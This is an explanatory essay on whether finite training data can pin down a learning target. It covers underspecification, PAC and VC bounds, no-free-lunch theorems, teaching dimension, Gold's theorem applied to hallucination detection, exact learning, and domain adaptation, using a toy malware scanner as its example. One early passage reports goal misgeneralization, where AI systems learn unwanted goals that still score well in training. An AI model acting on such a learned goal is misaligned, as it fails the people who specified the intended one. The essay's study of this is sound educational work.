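# Whether finite training data can reveal a precisely specified learning target

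## What it takes for examples to settle what a classifier should do

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Nobody knows how to write the full rule by hand for photographs, emails or computer code, so engineers collect a training set of examples, each consisting of an input and a label for the category somebody judged correct. A learning method uses the training set to produce a classifier, which people then use on inputs that nobody labelled. The target is the rule from inputs to correct labels that they want the classifier to learn.

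A program that stores its training examples and looks them up can score perfectly on them but is nearly useless. Domingos (2012), in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, gives the example of a spam filter that records only which of 100,000 dictionary words occur in an email. It has 2 to the power 100,000 possible inputs, so a future email will almost never match a stored one exactly. Engineers therefore hold some labelled examples back from training and use them only as a test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this practice the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

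The held-out test yields an error rate, the share of test inputs on which the classifier's answer differs from the label. This rate can change if the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing (a distribution shift). For a classifier meant to detect something harmful, a single error rate is not enough, because it doesn't distinguish false negatives (harmful cases that the classifier passes) from false positives (harmless cases that it flags). If 10 programs in 1,000 are malicious, a virus scanner that passes everything has an error rate of only 1% but misses every malicious program.

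### Three questions about the same classifier

Someone who asks whether a classifier has "enough data" may be asking any of these:

- Is the target stated for every input?
- Do the examples, together with the learner's assumptions, single it out?
- Can a test show that the trained classifier learned it?

A yes to one of them does not carry over to the next.

Primality is a precisely specified target because every whole number has a correct label, prime or not prime, even if it is so large that nobody has checked it. Targets about the everyday world are seldom this precise. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) give the traffic-light puzzle that websites use to screen out bots as a task whose designer can describe fairly easily what to look for. Even there, someone has to decide whether a tile showing only the pole counts. Classifying comments as offensive requires many more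 such decisions, and people may disagree about them.

A learner might see six numbers, with 3, 5 and 7 labelled prime and 4, 6 and 8 labelled not prime. The rules "prime" and "odd" both fit all six but disagree about 9, so the examples don't single out the target, even though it is precisely specified. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make the same distinction for AI systems that pursue goals. A designer can specify the wrong goal, but a system can also learn an unwanted goal from a correct specification if that goal produces good performance throughout training.

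Examples can also identify the target without showing that the trained program matches it. Suppose each input has 100 yes/no features, and everyone knows that the correct label simply copies one of them. Seven well-chosen examples are enough to find which one. Seven yes/no values can form 128 patterns, so an engineer can choose examples that give each feature a different pattern, and the labels will then match exactly one feature. This settles what the classifier should do, but a bug or a search that stopped early could still leave the trained software wrong on one input in a billion. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that rare.

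A proof about the software could close this gap, but a test cannot. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of claim by what would refute them. To certify a classifier's answer on a given input is to claim that it stays the same under every change of a stated kind, and one counterexample refutes that claim. A measured accuracy of, say, 95% allows for failures, so no single failure refutes it, but an attacker may still have a reliable way to cause one.

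Rudner and Toner similarly separate what the designer wants (the ideal specification) from the objective the designer gives the system (the design specification) and from what the system does (the revealed specification). For an image classifier, the design specification is typically "misclassify as few of these training images as possible", which stands in for "classify any image correctly". This substitution causes problems because the objective doesn't measure performance on images outside the training set.

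### A case with eight inputs

The counting is easy to follow for a malware scanner that checks only three facts about a program: whether it encrypts the user's files without permission (feature 1), whether it lacks a valid digital signature from a known publisher (feature 2), and whether it is larger than one megabyte (feature 3). The target is feature 1, so a program is malicious exactly when it encrypts files without permission. The training data happen to contain only programs that have both features 1 and 2 or neither.

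| Encrypts files (1) | No signature (2) | Over 1 MB (3) | In the data? | Rule "copy feature 1" (the target) | Rule "copy feature 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | harmless | harmless |
| no | no | yes | yes | harmless | harmless |
| yes | yes | no | yes | malicious | malicious |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | malicious | malicious |
| yes | no | no | no | malicious | harmless |
| yes | no | yes | no | malicious | harmless |
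| no | yes | no | no | harmless | malicious |
| no | yes | yes | no | harmless | malicious |

A classifier for eight inputs is a list of eight answers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Nilsson, 1998) uses the same space of three yes/no features and shows that each newly labelled input rules out exactly half of the remaining classifiers. Four labelled inputs therefore reduce the count from 256 to 16. These 16 (2⁴) are all the ways of filling in the four missing answers. On any unlabelled input, eight of them answer "malicious" and eight "harmless", so a majority vote would end in a tie. A million more programs of the same kind, on which features 1 and 2 agree, would leave the same 16 classifiers.

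Training data can't settle the choice between classifiers that fit it equally well, so a learning method also needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one of those classifiers over another. The term is neutral, and researchers have treated inductive bias as necessary since at least Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Nilsson describes two types. An absolute bias restricts the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers the method can choose from. A preference bias ranks the classifiers, for instance from simple to complicated, and the method selects the highest-ranked one that performs well enough on the training set.

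Suppose the scanner may use only rules that copy or reverse a single feature. Of the six such rules, two fit the examples: "copy feature 1" and "copy feature 2". Preferring the simpler rule does not help, because the two are equally simple, so the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the software tries the features. One more example settles the choice if features 1 and 2 differ in it. For instance, adding a signed program that encrypts files, labelled malicious, leaves only "copy feature 1", although three of the eight inputs still have no label. Nilsson gives a less restrictive example, which allows any classifier that separates the yes corners of a cube from the no corners with a flat plane. In this example, six labelled inputs out of eight leave exactly one classifier.

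Examples that settle the rule when the scanner is restricted to single features may not settle it when the scanner can also join two features by "and" or "or". With these rules added, four rules fit the original data: feature 1, feature 2, "1 and 2", and "1 or 2". The signed program that encrypts files eliminates two of them and leaves "feature 1" and "1 or 2", which only a harmless unsigned program can tell apart. If the target had been "1 or 2", the scanner restricted to single features would have returned the wrong rule while fitting all five examples perfectly. Whether examples settle the target therefore always depends on the assumptions as well as the examples. Theorems address how many examples a given hypothesis class requires.

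A learning task is underspecified when its data and assumptions leave at least two classifiers that fit equally well but disagree on inputs that matter. The scanner's task, with four examples and single-feature rules, is underspecified if the inputs in the lower half of the table matter. Usage varies somewhat. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that yield different predictions on inputs outside the training distribution. Neither definition separates harmful differences from harmless ones.

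Coverage is the extent to which the examples include the kinds of input that the classifier will receive or that an attacker will choose. Including a large share of the possible inputs can still be insufficient. The original four examples make up half of all possible inputs, but none of them separates the two rules. At realistic sizes, the share is also tiny. According to Domingos, a trillion examples cover about 10⁻¹⁸ of the input space when there are 100 features. The UK's AI Security Institute treats this as a general problem for AI safety. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, starts from the premise that training sets determine a model's behaviour only on the small share of inputs they contain, and that inductive bias governs the rest.

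A held-out test from the same source has the same gap. If features 1 and 2 agree in every test program, as they do in every training program, both rules score 100%. With only eight possible inputs, we can easily check whether the scanner learned the target by running it on all eight and comparing each answer with the target, but this is impractical with 100 features.

Label quality is how often the labels in the data match the target, but the toy case shows that this average can mislead. If somebody mistakenly labels one of the original malicious programs harmless, no single-feature rule fits the data, and the engineers have a sign that something is wrong. If the mistake is instead in the fifth example, so that the signed program that encrypts files is labeled harmless, the rule "copy feature 2" fits all five examples and the scanner learns to treat signed programs as harmless. Four of the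 five labels are correct in both cases, but the error does the most damage, and is hardest to notice, in the example that was supposed to decide between the rules.

### Which disagreements matter

Whether the lower half of the table deserves any attention depends on facts about the world, which a threat model supplies and a count of classifiers does not. A threat model states which harm a system has to prevent, who or what could cause that harm, and what they are able to do. Carlini and colleagues, writing about attacks on machine learning, break it down into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST, the American standards agency, defines *threat modeling* more broadly as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system, a piece of data or an environment. AI developers use the term at a larger scale. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling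 Framework* uses threat-modelling exercises to identify specific catastrophic outcomes, in areas such as chemical and biological risk, and the scenarios that could lead to them.

Under one threat model for the scanner, attackers cannot obtain a valid signature. Signed programs that encrypt files then never turn up, so the two fitting rules differ only on harmless unsigned programs, which "copy feature 2" flags by mistake, a nuisance to hobbyist programmers. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. The task is not underspecified for such a defender.

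In the other, attackers can steal a publisher's signing key. The rule "copy feature 2" then passes exactly the programs they will write. The absence of such programs from the training data does not protect the scanner, because the attackers choose what to send. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows the inner workings of the defence, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. An attacker who knows that the scanner trusts signatures will sign everything, so a kind of input that never appeared in training can become most of the malicious traffic in use.

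The attacker's capabilities must also suit the domain. Researchers studying image classifiers commonly limit the attacker to small pixel changes, assuming that such changes don't affect the correct label. But a malware attacker may rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues also recommend imagining an adversary to find rare accidents, since a system that withstands a determined attempt to make it fail will probably withstand bad luck too.

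Once engineers have written the threat model, they can derive a data specification and an error requirement from it. The data specification lists which inputs the data must include, how many of each, and the rule people must use to label them. If attackers can steal signing keys, the scanner's specification must include signed programs that encrypt files, and it might also require analysts to label each one by running it on an isolated machine. The error requirement sets the highest acceptable rate for a given kind of error, which is usually far lower for false negatives than for false positives.

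Sometimes the required examples cannot be obtained. The classifier can then abstain, passing the input to a person or a safe default instead of answering. With only the original four examples, the scanner could hold back every program on which its two surviving rules disagree. It would stop every signed program that encrypts files, and an analyst would have to review every harmless program that lacks a signature.

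## Proofs about how many examples a target requires

An engineer who knows which example would distinguish two rules can collect it. More often, the engineer has to train on whatever examples arrive, such as the programs customers uploaded last month, and needs to know how many are enough. Learning theory, the mathematical study of such questions, has a standard answer for examples drawn at random.

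A larger malware scanner might check 20 warning signs, each either present or absent in a program. Its hypothesis class contains every rule of the form "malicious if the program shows at least one sign on this list". Each sign is either on the list or off it, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists, including the empty list, which flags nothing.

### A bound for random examples

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, proves the bound under two assumptions. The first, called realizability, is that some rule in the hypothesis class H makes no errors. The second is that the examples are drawn independently at random from a single distribution, which sets how often each possible input turns up. The theorem's error rate is measured on that same distribution. The learner may return any rule that fits all m examples.

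A random sample can always be misleading, so the theorem has two tolerances. ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of getting a classifier whose error rate exceeds ε. The learned classifier is therefore "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC learning its name. The proof has four steps.

1. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
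2. The draws are independent, so a given bad rule fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−εm).
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that any bad rule fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm).
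4. If no bad rule fits, whatever the learner returns has an error of at most ε. Setting |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the number of examples that is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For the scanner with 20 signs, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum is 16.86, and dividing by 0.01 gives 1,686 examples. With that many examples, a given bad rule has at most about one chance in 21 million of fitting the sample. There are about a million rules, so the chance that at least one bad rule fits is at most one in 20.

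The error requirement affects the size of the data set far more than the confidence or the number of rules does. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples, and making the confidence a hundred times stricter (δ = 0.05%) adds about 460. But lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten, to almost 17,000. This is a reason to take the error requirement from the threat model instead of picking a round number.

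The theorem cannot guarantee zero error. The textbook explains that a random sample might, by bad luck, consist of the same input repeated, and that even a representative sample is finite and can miss fine details of the distribution.

An attacker may use exactly these details. Suppose one sign, disabling the computer's backups, belongs on the list, but only one program in 1,000 shows it and no other listed sign. A rule that omits the sign misses all of those programs, yet its error rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed. A sample of 1,686 programs has a 19% chance of containing none of them, and then nothing in the data indicates whether the sign belongs on the list. If attackers start to write only programs of this kind, a scanner using that rule will miss all of them. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the distribution that supplied the examples.

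Without the realizability assumption, the textbook's bound for finite classes becomes 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 351,000 examples for the same scanner. The guarantee also gets weaker, because it only places the classifier's error within one percentage point of the error of the best rule in the class. If the best list of warning signs misclassifies 5% of programs, a scanner that misclassifies 6% of them meets the guarantee.

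### Infinite hypothesis classes

The formula gives no finite bound when H is infinite, but some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose the scanner computes a single risk score and flags every program whose score exceeds a threshold, which could be any real number. The learner can misclassify only programs whose scores fall between the nearest examples on either side of the true threshold, and *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that ln(2/δ)/ε random examples are enough, which is 369 with the same tolerances as before.

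The number of examples required depends on how many different ways the class can label a given set of inputs. A class *shatters* a set of k inputs if its rules produce all 2ᵏ possible labellings of them. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single score, because some thresholds flag it and others pass it. They cannot shatter two different scores, because no threshold flags the lower one and passes the higher one, so their VC dimension is 1.

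Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, where a point counts as positive if it lies inside, have a VC dimension of 4. They can produce every labelling of some sets of four points, but not of any set of five. A rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of a set contains the whole set. These are at most four points, so at least one of the five is left over, and no rectangle can label it negative and the others positive. The number of adjustable parameters equals the VC dimension in these examples, but not in general. The textbook describes a class of sine waves with one parameter, the frequency, whose VC dimension is infinite.

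Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced this dimension around 1970. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, the number of random examples required lies between C₁(d + ln(1/δ))/ε and C₂(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. Sauer's lemma, the key step in the proof, shows that once the number of inputs m exceeds d, the number of labellings the class can produce grows only as a power of m. For example, thresholds produce only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of 100 different scores. The proof can then apply the union bound to this small number of labellings rather than to the infinitely many rules.

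### When every labelling is allowed

The class of all possible classifiers shatters every set of inputs. With 20 yes/no features, there are about a million distinct inputs, but the finite-class formula gives 73 million examples for an error of 1%, so the formula has no advantage over looking up every input.

No cleverer formula could help. For any input x outside the training set, we can pair each possible target with the one that differs from it only at x. Both targets in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner returns the same classifier for both, and its answer on x is right for one and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right about x for exactly half of the targets that fit the data. The eight-to-eight tie in the three-feature scanner was an example. According to *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, it follows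 that if all targets are equally likely, no predictor beats any other on unseen inputs, not even the one that does worst on the training set.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. The version in *Understanding Machine Learning* states that for every learner and every sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no errors but the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. This version does not average over targets.

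The constants 1/8 and 1/7 come from averaging over all possible labellings. With 2m equally likely inputs, a sample of m leaves at least half of them unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one target must therefore give an expected error of 1/4 or more. For that target, if the error reaches 1/8 with probability p, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7. If there are k times as many possible inputs as examples, the bound on the expected error becomes 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 49.5% when k is 100. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) turns the textbook's theorem into a formal proof that a computer can check.

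An obvious reply is that real targets are not drawn at random from all possible labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all long strings of labels are incompressible, and at most one in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets, including image collections and tables from several fields, the result was far smaller than the raw labels, even counting the size of the network.

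The researchers also found that the networks themselves are biased towards simple answers. Networks designed for photographs generalised well on tables of data, such as airline delays, that the researchers had rearranged into images. The language model GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained language models with random weights somewhat favoured them.

This preference can replace a small hypothesis class in the mathematics. Each rule h gets a weight P(h) before any data is seen, with more weight for shorter descriptions, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. For a rule with a 1,000-bit description, that term is about 693, however many other rules the network could have represented. With 100,000 random examples and 95% confidence, the version of the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use limits the true error to 5.9 percentage points above the training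 error.

Goldblum and colleagues' bound is a good answer to anyone who cites the no free lunch theorems as proof that machine learning cannot work. It is much weaker reassurance about particular inputs, because it concerns average error on the distribution that supplied the examples. Goldblum and colleagues separate their claim from the question of why models fail on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

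Simplicity also depends on how one describes the data. *Limitations* gives an example with three yes/no features, x, y and z. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" is complicated in those terms. But one can describe the same eight inputs with three other features, a, b and c. Feature a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b when x and y differ, and c when y and z differ. In this description the complicated rule is just a, while the simple rule y becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true". Nothing in the data makes either description the natural one, although people tend to record data in forms that suit the task.

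For rare dangers, a preference for simplicity can point the wrong way. "Nothing is dangerous" is about as simple as a rule can be.

### Identifying a target exactly

Suppose a system has 2²⁰ possible inputs, and at most one of them is dangerous. There are 1,048,577 possible rules, so the PAC bound again gives about 1,686 random examples for an error of 1%. This guarantee is almost worthless here because, if all inputs are equally likely, a classifier that flags nothing has an error of at most one in a million without seeing any data.

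Showing that no input is dangerous requires examples of all 1,048,576 inputs. If the examples leave out any input x, the rules "only x is dangerous" and "nothing is dangerous" fit the training set equally well. This is true even if an expert who knows the answer selects the examples.

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) measure how many labelled examples a teacher who knows the target needs to rule out every other target in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the smallest number that is enough for the hardest target. Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every learner that fits its data. Otherwise teacher and learner could agree on a code in which, say, showing input 17 means "the target is rule 17", and one example would always be enough.

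A class of rules under which either no input or exactly one input is dangerous provably has the largest teaching dimension possible, one less than the number of rules, although its VC dimension is only 1. The difficulty comes entirely from the rule that no input is dangerous, because identifying it requires showing that every input is safe. If one input is dangerous, showing that input is enough to identify the target. The teaching dimension therefore falls to 1 if the learner already knows that exactly one input is dangerous.

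Later researchers found this definition too strict for many purposes and proposed less strict ones. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) uses the same kind of class to show why. A learner that trusts its teacher could assume the teacher would have shown it a dangerous input if one existed, and so conclude "none" from a single harmless example. This works only if the teacher knows the answer. Security testers who have tried 10,000 inputs and found no danger don't know whether any of the remaining million are dangerous, so the learner can conclude little about those inputs from the lack of a dangerous example.

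In other classes, choosing the examples greatly reduces the number needed. Twenty programs that each show a different warning sign identify the scanner's list exactly, since each label reveals whether that sign is on it. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) reports that a teacher can specify a threshold to any accuracy with two examples, one score just above it and one just below. A learner that has to choose its own questions must repeatedly halve the range containing the threshold, so the number of questions grows with log(1/ε). An accuracy of one in a thousand takes about ten.

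| Hypothesis class | Random examples that suffice for 1% error at 95% confidence | Well-chosen examples that identify the target exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of 20 warning signs | 1,686 | at most 20 |
| "None" or "exactly one" of 2²⁰ inputs is dangerous | 1,686 | 1 if one is dangerous, 1,048,576 if none is |
| Every labelling of 2²⁰ inputs | 73 million by the formula | 1,048,576 |

A data specification made of the 20 chosen programs needs few examples, but it relies even more heavily than the random sample on the rule having the assumed form. Suppose the true rule is that a program is malicious when signs 3 and 7 occur together. All 20 single-sign programs are then harmless, so the scanner learns an empty list and flags nothing. A random sample would probably have included some programs with both signs, and the engineers would have noticed that no list fits.

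### Examples of one kind only

The examples so far have been labeled and could come from either category, but often examples from only one category are available. A company may have millions of harmless programs but no samples of next year's malware. Similarly, a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, without a collection of sentences that nobody should write.

E. Mark Gold studied this problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). The target is one set of sentences from a known collection of possible sets. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target, in which every target sentence eventually appears, and it guesses the whole set after each one. It identifies the target "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner does not have to detect when it has reached that point.

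Gold found that some simple collections of sets cannot be learned even by this generous standard. One such collection consists of an infinite set of sentences and all of its finite subsets. An opponent can defeat a learner by first repeating sentence 1 until the learner guesses the set that contains only sentence 1. The learner must eventually guess this, because that set might be the target. The opponent then adds sentence 2, repeats both until the learner guesses the set of those two, and continues in this way. The full sequence lists every sentence of the infinite set, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

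The underlying problem is overgeneralisation, which means guessing a set that is too large. Every later correct sentence fits such a guess, so the learner never discovers the mistake, whereas a later sentence will fall outside a guess that is too small. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition under which a learner can avoid this problem. Every set L in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of members of L that no proper subset of L in the collection contains in full. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without overgeneralising. The collection made up of the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on meets the condition. The number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any set in the collection that contains i also contains all of its multiples.

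A filter that learns only from harmless programs can fail the tell-tale condition. Suppose there are infinitely many possible programs and at most one is dangerous. Any finite set of harmless programs is consistent with a dangerous one outside it, so "all harmless" has no tell-tale, and no learner can identify the target from harmless examples alone. With labelled examples of both kinds, a learner can guess "all harmless" until a dangerous program appears. This method is correct in the limit in either case, but as long as no dangerous program has appeared, the learner can't rule out that one will.

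Philosophers and linguists have argued for decades about what Gold's theorem shows. Johnson (2004) describes a common argument that children must have innate knowledge of language because they receive little information about which sentences are wrong. Johnson notes that many people see Gold's theorem as the precise mathematical form of this argument.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied the same framework to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by language models. Here K is the set of true statements and G is the set of statements the model can produce. A detector reads an endless sequence of true statements, can check whether any statement is in G, and must decide in the limit whether G contains anything false. They proved that a detector exists for a collection of possible sets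 K exactly when Gold's kind of learner can identify the sets in that collection.

One half of the proof is straightforward. A detector can run the identification method, treat its current guess as the truth, and check more and more of the model's statements against it. The other half turns a detector into an identification method. Take each candidate set in the collection and pretend that it is the output of a language model. Candidates that lack some true statement drop out when that statement appears in the sequence. Candidates that contain all the truths and some falsehoods survive this test, but the detector eventually reports that they hallucinate. The earliest candidate on the list to pass both tests is, in the end, the true set. So detecting hallucinations from true statements alone is as hard as learning the whole truth. (Karbasi and colleagues offer the multiples of i as a collection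 for which detection is impossible. This is a slip, since those sets do have tell-tales.)

Labelled false statements remove the difficulty. The detector checks each false statement as it arrives and reports a hallucination if the model can produce it. This works for every collection whose members can be numbered. Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, in which people flag bad answers.

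The theorem's support is fairly loose because it assumes that every false statement eventually arrives with a correct label, whereas human raters label a small number of answers and sometimes label them wrongly. The paper leaves open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. A verdict that the model hallucinates is final, since it rests on a specific false statement, but a verdict that it does not hallucinate remains provisional at every step.

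### Whether general intelligence needs exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that AI research has wrongly pursued statistical learning instead of exact learning. They define statistical learning as seeking a low average error on some distribution, as in the PAC bound, and exact learning as requiring a correct answer on every valid input. Angluin studied exact learning in 1988 with learners that can ask whether a given input belongs to the target or whether a proposed rule is correct. If the rule is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample. György and colleagues argue that deductive reasoning needs exactness because one wrong step can invalidate a conclusion, and that users of a general-purpose system will bring it problems from distributions its developers never saw.

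The central theorem generalizes the argument about the single dangerous input. Let p be the smallest probability, over all pairs of rules in the class, that two rules disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, there is at least an even chance that none of them falls where the closest pair disagrees. If none does, the learner cannot tell those two rules apart. Its overall probability of failure is therefore at least 1/4 for at least one rule in the class.

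The best illustration is the comparison of two numbers. Suppose a learner sees pairs of 32-digit binary numbers and has to find out whether the target is "the left number is greater" or "the left number is greater or equal". Both rules are simple, each label appears about half the time, and every possible pair can occur in the data. But the rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens on average once in 2³² random pairs, so the learner needs at least two billion random examples to choose reliably. A teacher could show which of the two rules is correct with one labeled pair of equal numbers.

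György and colleagues use a symmetry argument to extend the lower bound from the worst target in a class to the one target a practical learner has to learn. Swapping the left and right numbers and then exchanging the two labels turns "greater or equal" into "greater". Common ways of training simple neural networks treat all input positions alike and both labels alike, so they have no built-in bias toward either rule, and the lower bound applies to them on this particular target.

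Tests of language models in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) support the distinction between high accuracy and exactness. Sato tried every problem of one size, then of the next, until the model made its first mistake. In January 2026, answering directly and without tools, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126, nearly 16,000 products, and then gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It also could not tell whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. Two versions of an older model, Qwen2.5, were both 98.6% accurate on products up to 99 × 99, but one made its first error just above 33 and the other just above 42. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, so these particular mistakes are dated, but the method shows how much checking is needed to support even a modest claim of zero errors.

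There are several arguments against the conclusion that general intelligence needs exact learning. People make mistakes in mental arithmetic and deduction, and nobody denies them general intelligence because of it. They write things down, check their work and use calculators. Sato notes that a model with a calculator might have no upper limit on the products it gets right, though it could still fail to use the tool or misread the result. György and colleagues reply that such a system depends on a learned component to translate ordinary language into formal terms, and they cite a 2025 system whose translations were correct 76% of the time on familiar problems and 46% on unfamiliar ones. This is a fair criticism of that system, but it does not show that the translator has to be perfect, since a system can also translate a problem several times and compare the results.

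Another objection is that ordinary methods keep making progress, and György and colleagues take it seriously. The failures they list come from models of 2023 to 2025, and they acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported problems. Developers may reach exactness, or something close enough, by adding data wherever a model fails, which amounts to assembling a teaching set by trial and error. *The New Associationism* (2026) treats the successes of deep learning as evidence that the statistical approach to learning was right all along. The lower bounds do not refute this objection, because they apply to random examples, whereas developers can choose theirs, and a suitable set can be tiny. For one standard type of learner, which draws a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, György and colleagues prove that 2d + 2 examples always suffice for d yes/no features, or 130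 for the pairs of 32-digit numbers. They add that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute.

They also tried an intermediate approach, training a small language model on logic puzzles with every reasoning step written out and testing it on puzzles from a different generator. Earlier work had found that models trained only on questions and answers did badly when the generator changed. The model trained on written steps was 99.9% accurate on the new puzzles, but still not exact.

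The missing 0.1% hardly matters if the puzzles arrive at random and mistakes do little harm, but it matters a great deal if an attacker picks the puzzles. György and colleagues are right that unlikely mistakes become a safety concern when the consequences are catastrophic. But checking for exactness by testing a network on every pair of 32-digit binary numbers would take 2⁶⁴ runs, about 18 billion billion, so they look to formal proofs about the network instead.

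Both the teaching set and the proof require someone who can state the target. György and colleagues accept that generalising to every input is impossible when only data define the task, as in recognising images or speech. The case for exact learning therefore applies to arithmetic, logic and the comparison of numbers, where a short program gives the right answer for any input. It does not apply to a filter for offensive comments, because no such program exists to teach from or to check the filter against.

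## Proofs about inputs the examples do not cover

The PAC bound limits a classifier's error only on the distribution that supplied its examples. Ben-David (2012) pointed out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in learning theory have the same restriction, because they assume that training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution. A malware scanner rarely works under such conditions, because publishers release new programs every week and attackers adapt to what gets through.

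A modest shift between training and use can raise the error rate only by a limited amount. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in training, then no mistake is either, so the error rate in use is at most w times the error rate on the training distribution. For example, a scanner with an error rate of 0.1% on the training distribution stays at or below 1% in use if no program becomes more than ten times as common. But if an input that occurs in use had no chance of appearing in training, no value of w is large enough. If this is true of every program in use, a scanner that makes no errors on the training distribution can be wrong about all of them.

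### Training on one distribution and using another

Researchers use the term *domain adaptation* for training on labelled examples from one distribution and using the classifier on another. Ben-David and several colleagues proved the standard bound in 2010, and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) writes it out in this form:

error in use ≤ error in training + d + λ

Any two rules in the hypothesis class disagree at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on inputs in use. The term d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules. The other term, λ, is the smallest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule in the class achieves.

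*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches the proof, which compares the learned rule with the rule h* that achieves λ. Wherever the learned rule errs in use, either h* errs too or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher in use than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them errs. Adding these rates gives the bound.

In the three-feature scanner, suppose the choice is between "copy feature 1", which is the target, and "copy feature 2". The two rules agree on all the training data. In use, they disagree only on signed programs that encrypt files, which make up 10% of programs. Then d is 10%, and λ is zero because "copy feature 1" is always right. The bound for "copy feature 2" is 0 + 10% + 0, which equals its error in use.

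An engineer can estimate d without labels, because checking where two rules disagree requires only inputs. Searching all pairs of rules in a large class may be impractical, though. Estimating λ requires labels for the inputs encountered in use, which the engineer lacks.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* whether weaker assumptions would be enough. One candidate is covariate shift, where the frequencies of inputs change but the rule that labels them does not. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), covariate shift isn't enough even when combined with a small λ or a small d. If both λ and d are small, the simplest method, training on the available examples and ignoring the shift, works.

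The three-feature scanner shows what goes wrong when only d is large. A single rule in the class labels every program, but the training data provide no reason to choose it over "copy feature 2".

An artificial example shows what can go wrong when only λ is large. Suppose a scanner flags programs above some threshold on a risk score from 1 to 1,000. The training programs are spread evenly over the even scores and are all malicious, while the programs in use are spread evenly over the odd scores and are all harmless. The rule "even scores are malicious" labels both groups correctly. Two thresholds disagree only on a run of consecutive scores, about half of them even, so d is at most 0.2%. But a scanner trained on the first group will flag everything, so it will be wrong about every program in use.

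A common remedy is to reweight the training examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the inputs in use. Ben David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that the learner cannot distinguish from its data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other. Another remedy is to train a network to represent the training inputs and the inputs in use so that they look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that this cannot create labels for a region where the training data have none.

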